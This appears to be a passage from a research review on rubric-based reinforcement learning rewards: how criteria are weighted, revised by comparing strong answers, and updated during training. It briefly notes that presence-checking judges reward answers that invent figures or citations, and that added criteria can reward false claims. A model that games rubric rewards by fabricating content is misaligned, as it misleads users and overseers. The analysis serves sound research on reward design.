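A useful test for such cases, from Tkachenko and colleagues' instructions, is whether an answer could reach the right conclusion by another valid route and still fail the criterion. If it could, the instructions tell the model to drop the criterion, lower its weight or reword it to accept any valid route. A criterion requiring the emergency call passes this test, as do criteria requiring a diagnosis that the evidence settles or anything the user explicitly requested. A second test is where the required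 content would come from. If a criterion demands a figure or citation that is not in the prompt, derivable from it or common knowledge, a judge that checks only for its presence will reward answers that make one up.

Essential criteria also need enough weight. Aich and colleagues calculated that an answer failing only the most lightly weighted essential criterion in an expert-written rubric keeps, on average, 95 per cent of its score. In 10 of the 48 rubrics where they could compare weight with importance, the less essential criteria tended to carry more points. A panel of five simulated experts, all played by GPT-5.5, decided what was essential, so some of these cases may be the model's mistakes and not the human authors'.

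Mehta and colleagues suggest separating required content from optional extras. Their reward has three parts:

$$r=\frac{1}{n_R}\sum_{i\in R}s_i+\frac{a}{n_B}\sum_{j\in B}s_j-\frac{b}{n_P}\sum_{k\in P}(1-s_k)$$

Here $s$ is 1 if the answer satisfies a criterion and 0 if not. $R$, $B$ and $P$ are the sets of required, bonus and penalty criteria, $n_R$, $n_B$ and $n_P$ are the number of criteria in each, and $a$ and $b$ set the size of the bonuses and penalties. A bonus criterion is meant to raise the score of an answer that includes something extra without lowering the score of one that leaves it out.

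But this distinction disappears under GRPO. The penalty term equals $-b$ plus $b/n_P$ for every penalty criterion the answer satisfies, and the constant $-b$ cancels out. All three kinds then act like ordinary criteria with different weights, so an answer without the bonus scores lower than an otherwise equal answer with it. Labelling an item "bonus" protects a better answer that omits it only to the extent that the item's weight is small. Mehta and colleagues did not test bonuses or penalties in their instruction-following experiment, where every criterion was required.

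### Why mistakes among the best answers matter most

For a better answer to score higher, the rubric has to separate excellent answers from good ones. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in an idealised form of training, this matters much more than ranking poor answers correctly. The training maximises a reward $r$ but penalises the model for drifting from its starting point, $\pi_0$. The optimal result gives each answer $y$ a probability proportional to:

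$$\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

A smaller $\beta$ weakens the penalty and allows more change. Because the reward is in the exponent, the highest-reward answers quickly come to dominate.

Suppose we measure an answer's true quality by its rank among the starting model's answers, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. An imperfect reward uses the same scale but puts some answers in the wrong order. If $q(u)$ is the true quality of the answer that the reward places at $u$, the average true quality after training is:

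$$\frac{\int_0^1 q(u)\,e^{u/\beta}\,du}{\beta\,(e^{1/\beta}-1)}$$

The factor $e^{u/\beta}$ sets the weight of each part of the scale. With $\beta=0.1$, the top tenth of the scale gets 63 per cent of the weight and the bottom half gets less than 1 per cent. A perfect reward, for which $q(u)=u$, raises average quality from 0.50 to 0.90. Reversing the order of the worse half of the answers leaves the average at 0.90, but reversing the better half lowers it to 0.60.

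The theorem assumes that the reward never gives two answers of different quality the same score, but rubrics often do. If the better half of answers all tied for the top score, and training almost eliminated the rest, average quality would be about 0.75. A content list that all good answers satisfy would therefore help the model avoid bad answers but not progress from good to excellent ones.

The theorem applies only to answers the starting model can already produce, so "best" here means the best of those. It also describes the ideal end point of training, which a GRPO run may not reach.

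### Comparing two strong answers

To improve scoring at the top of the scale, Zhang and colleagues start with a rubric that GPT-4.1 writes from the prompt alone. They use it to score answers from models stronger than the one being trained. GPT-4.1 then compares the two highest-scoring answers, looks for differences that the rubric doesn't capture, and revises the criteria to include them. They repeat these steps so that the revisions focus on the answers that the current rubric rates highest.

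The researchers used these rubrics to train Qwen3-8B-Base and compared its answers with those of Qwen3-8B, the finished version of that model. They varied the answers GPT-4.1 compared. "Good" answers came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and "great" ones from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. The diverse set contained one answer from each of sixteen leading models of the time. In the table, accuracy is how often the answer GPT-4.1 preferred without a rubric also scored higher under the rubric, with ties counted as errors. The pairs of strong answers came from Qwen3-8B and the weak pairs from the base model.

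| Rubric | Health win rate (%) | HealthBench score | Finance win rate (%) | Accuracy, strong answers (%) | Accuracy, weak answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written from the prompt | 21.7 | 0.300 | 37.2 | 40.3 | 66.2 |
| Revised with one good pair | 22.4 | 0.291 | 39.1 | 42.2 | 67.9 |
| Revised with one great pair | 26.5 | 0.316 | 42.2 | 45.8 | 66.7 |
| Revised with four great pairs | 31.4 | 0.335 | 48.9 | 49.2 | 68.9 |
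| Revised with four great, diverse pairs | 34.4 | 0.351 | 49.6 | 47.9 | 69.8 |

The full method raised the health win rate from 21.7 to 34.4 per cent and accuracy among strong answers from 40.3 to 47.9 per cent. Accuracy among weak answers improved by less than half as much. In longer training runs, models trained on the original rubrics peaked early and then got worse. The fully revised rubrics delayed this decline but did not prevent it.

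The fairest comparison is between one good pair and one great pair, because only the quality of the answers differs. That difference in quality accounts for about 4 points of the improvement in health. The gain from one pair to four could come from extra rounds of revision as well as from better answers. Diversity raised the win rate but slightly lowered accuracy among strong answers, so that accuracy doesn't fully explain why training improved.

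GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the win rates. Zhang and colleagues used the same model to avoid disagreements between the rubric writer and the judge, but the trained model may have learned GPT-4.1's preferences as a result. The rise in the HealthBench score is reassuring because physicians wrote those criteria. However, *RubricArmor* found that the advantage of these rubrics on another model disappeared after it controlled for length and style. Zhang and colleagues also limited one of their two general-purpose collections to prompts with an objectively better response, leaving out creative and other open-ended prompts. Results from that collection therefore provide little evidence about questions with many good answers, where headroom matters most.

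### Where the new ceiling comes from

The main published example of a rubric revision concerns a girl with pain at the inner corner of her eye, chills and double vision. Two answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro diagnose a blood clot in the cavernous sinus, a large vein behind the eye, and both score 18 out of 20. GPT-4.1 then adds a criterion that the response mentions that urgent imaging is required to confirm the diagnosis, which only one answer does. That answer also gets a point for noting that other nerves may be affected, and it scores 25 out of 27 on the revised rubric, while the other scores 22.

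Both new items are inclusion criteria. The revised rubric can distinguish these two answers, but it would give no credit for a better idea than imaging. The losing answer explains how infection could spread backwards through veins without valves, and neither version of the rubric gives credit for that explanation.

This example seems fairly typical, judging by the statistics on revisions. The largest category, at 16.7 per cent, added requirements for explicit statements or justifications. Only 5.6 per cent broadened a criterion to accept several approaches, and these came more often from comparing good answers than from comparing great ones. So comparing stronger answers mainly produced a more demanding list of criteria.

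The rubric's ceiling then rises from the best answer GPT-4.1 would have written from the prompt to the best answer in the sample, or to a combination of the strengths of several. This is an improvement because an author can often recognise a good point without having thought of it. But GPT-4.1 still classifies which differences count as strengths. The instructions do not indicate which answer is better, so a strength it fails to identify will not enter the rubric.

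Tkachenko and colleagues look for gaps in a rubric without needing a second strong answer. A model writes an answer that satisfies every criterion, and a separate call to the model, without the rubric, lists what a good answer would still need. The model also writes the weakest plausible answer that still passes, then lists its faults. Adding criteria from the weak answers raised the average rank correlation with expert-written rubrics from 0.362 to 0.388, and also adding those from the strong answers raised it only to 0.395. This may understate the value of the strong answers, because agreement with an expert's rubric doesn't measure whether a new criterion goes beyond what the expert knew. In both cases, all the new knowledge comes from the model that writes the rubric.

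### Revising criteria during training

A rubric that an author finishes before training can't include a good idea that the model has only during training. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* therefore revises each rubric as training proceeds:

1. For each prompt, the current model writes eight answers, and an earlier version of it writes eight more.
2. Another model, o3-mini, compares them in pairs and turns any meaningful differences that the rubric doesn't cover into new weighted criteria.
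3. After removing duplicates, it adds about eight criteria to the human-written ones, and the judge scores the answers with the longer list.

The paper illustrates this with a question about how to test for carbon dioxide. The original rubric gives 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. Two answers earn these points, but one adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, and the other adds an unnecessary remark about solubility. The paper treats the first addition as a strength that the original rubric does not reward. But the claim is false, because sulphur dioxide also turns limewater milky. The example therefore also shows a risk of the method, since the new criterion will reward a false statement if o3-mini rates it as a strength.

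The formal argument for adding criteria treats true quality as a weighted sum of listed and missing criteria. Let $g_U$ be the direction in which true quality would push the model and $g_R$ the direction in which the rubric pushes it. Then:

$$\lVert g_U-g_R\rVert\le C\,\lVert w_I\rVert_1$$

$C$ depends on the model, and $\lVert w_I\rVert_1$ is the total absolute weight of the missing criteria. Adding a missing criterion lowers this upper limit on the error. But the argument assumes that the new criterion is part of true quality and has the right weight. The limewater example shows that this is not guaranteed.

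Training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct this way improved results by up to 8 per cent over training with the fixed human rubrics, across public benchmarks and the paper's own test questions. The rubrics for those test questions contain only the original human criteria, so adding criteria during training helped the model meet even the ones that people had written.

The new knowledge in this method comes from the model in training. The instructions forbid o3-mini to add a criterion from its own knowledge that neither answer supports. The standard for a top score can therefore rise as the model improves, which a fixed list doesn't allow. A sampled answer with a better treatment can earn more than the others in the same training step if o3-mini recognises it as better, but the rubric can't reward a treatment that no sampled answer contains.

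*DR Tulu* (2025) also uses evolving rubrics, to train a model that answers research questions. The model can search the web and read pages, and its instructions require retrieved evidence for every non-trivial claim. If a criterion came from an answer that had found a recent study, the rubric could reward a fact that its author didn't know and the model couldn't have supplied without searching.

### Pairing specific items with general guidelines

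Goel and colleagues have a language model read a published paper and extract a research goal, a list of features that a good plan must have, and a reference plan. Another model cuts each list to ten items and picks the best of up to three such sets from each paper. The items can therefore include lessons that the paper's researchers learned only by doing the work.

The grading combines these items with seven general guidelines, which require that a plan:

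- handles all the criteria
- gives a detailed, specific solution
- has no overlooked flaws
- justifies its choices well
- is efficient in cost and effort
- raises no ethical problems
- is consistent as a whole

For each item, the judge finds the relevant part of the plan and lists any guidelines that part violates. The plan gets credit for the item only if that part violates none. For example, a plan that mentions a control experiment would get no credit for it if the experiment were badly designed or needlessly expensive.

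This lets the better of two plans score higher even when both cover the same ten items, because the guidelines require qualities that the reference plan might lack. But the selection step partly undoes this. It grades the reference plan in the same way and favours sets in which that plan scores well, so it tends to discard rubrics that the reference plan fails.

Goel and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B with this reward, with an unchanged copy of the model as the judge. They also penalised plans over a strict length limit, because early runs produced much longer plans. In a study that took 225 hours, machine-learning experts preferred the trained model's plans for 70 per cent of goals and approved 84 per cent of the rubric items. On medical papers and new preprints, a panel of frontier models graded plans with the rubrics, and scores improved by 12 to 22 per cent in relative terms. Goel and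 colleagues also report that removing either the specific items or the general guidelines made the training less effective.

The experts' preference is stronger evidence than the rubric scores because it doesn't depend on how many listed items a plan contains. But the experts compared the model with its earlier version, not with the researchers whose papers supplied the rubrics. A plan better than the researchers' could lose points whenever an item describes their method instead of the goal. In the rubric for tool documentation, the first five items mostly restate what the task asks for, but later ones require trial and error and a rule that stops revision by comparing consecutive versions of the text. A plan with a better way to decide when the documentation is finished would fail the item on stopping, however well it followed the seven guidelines.
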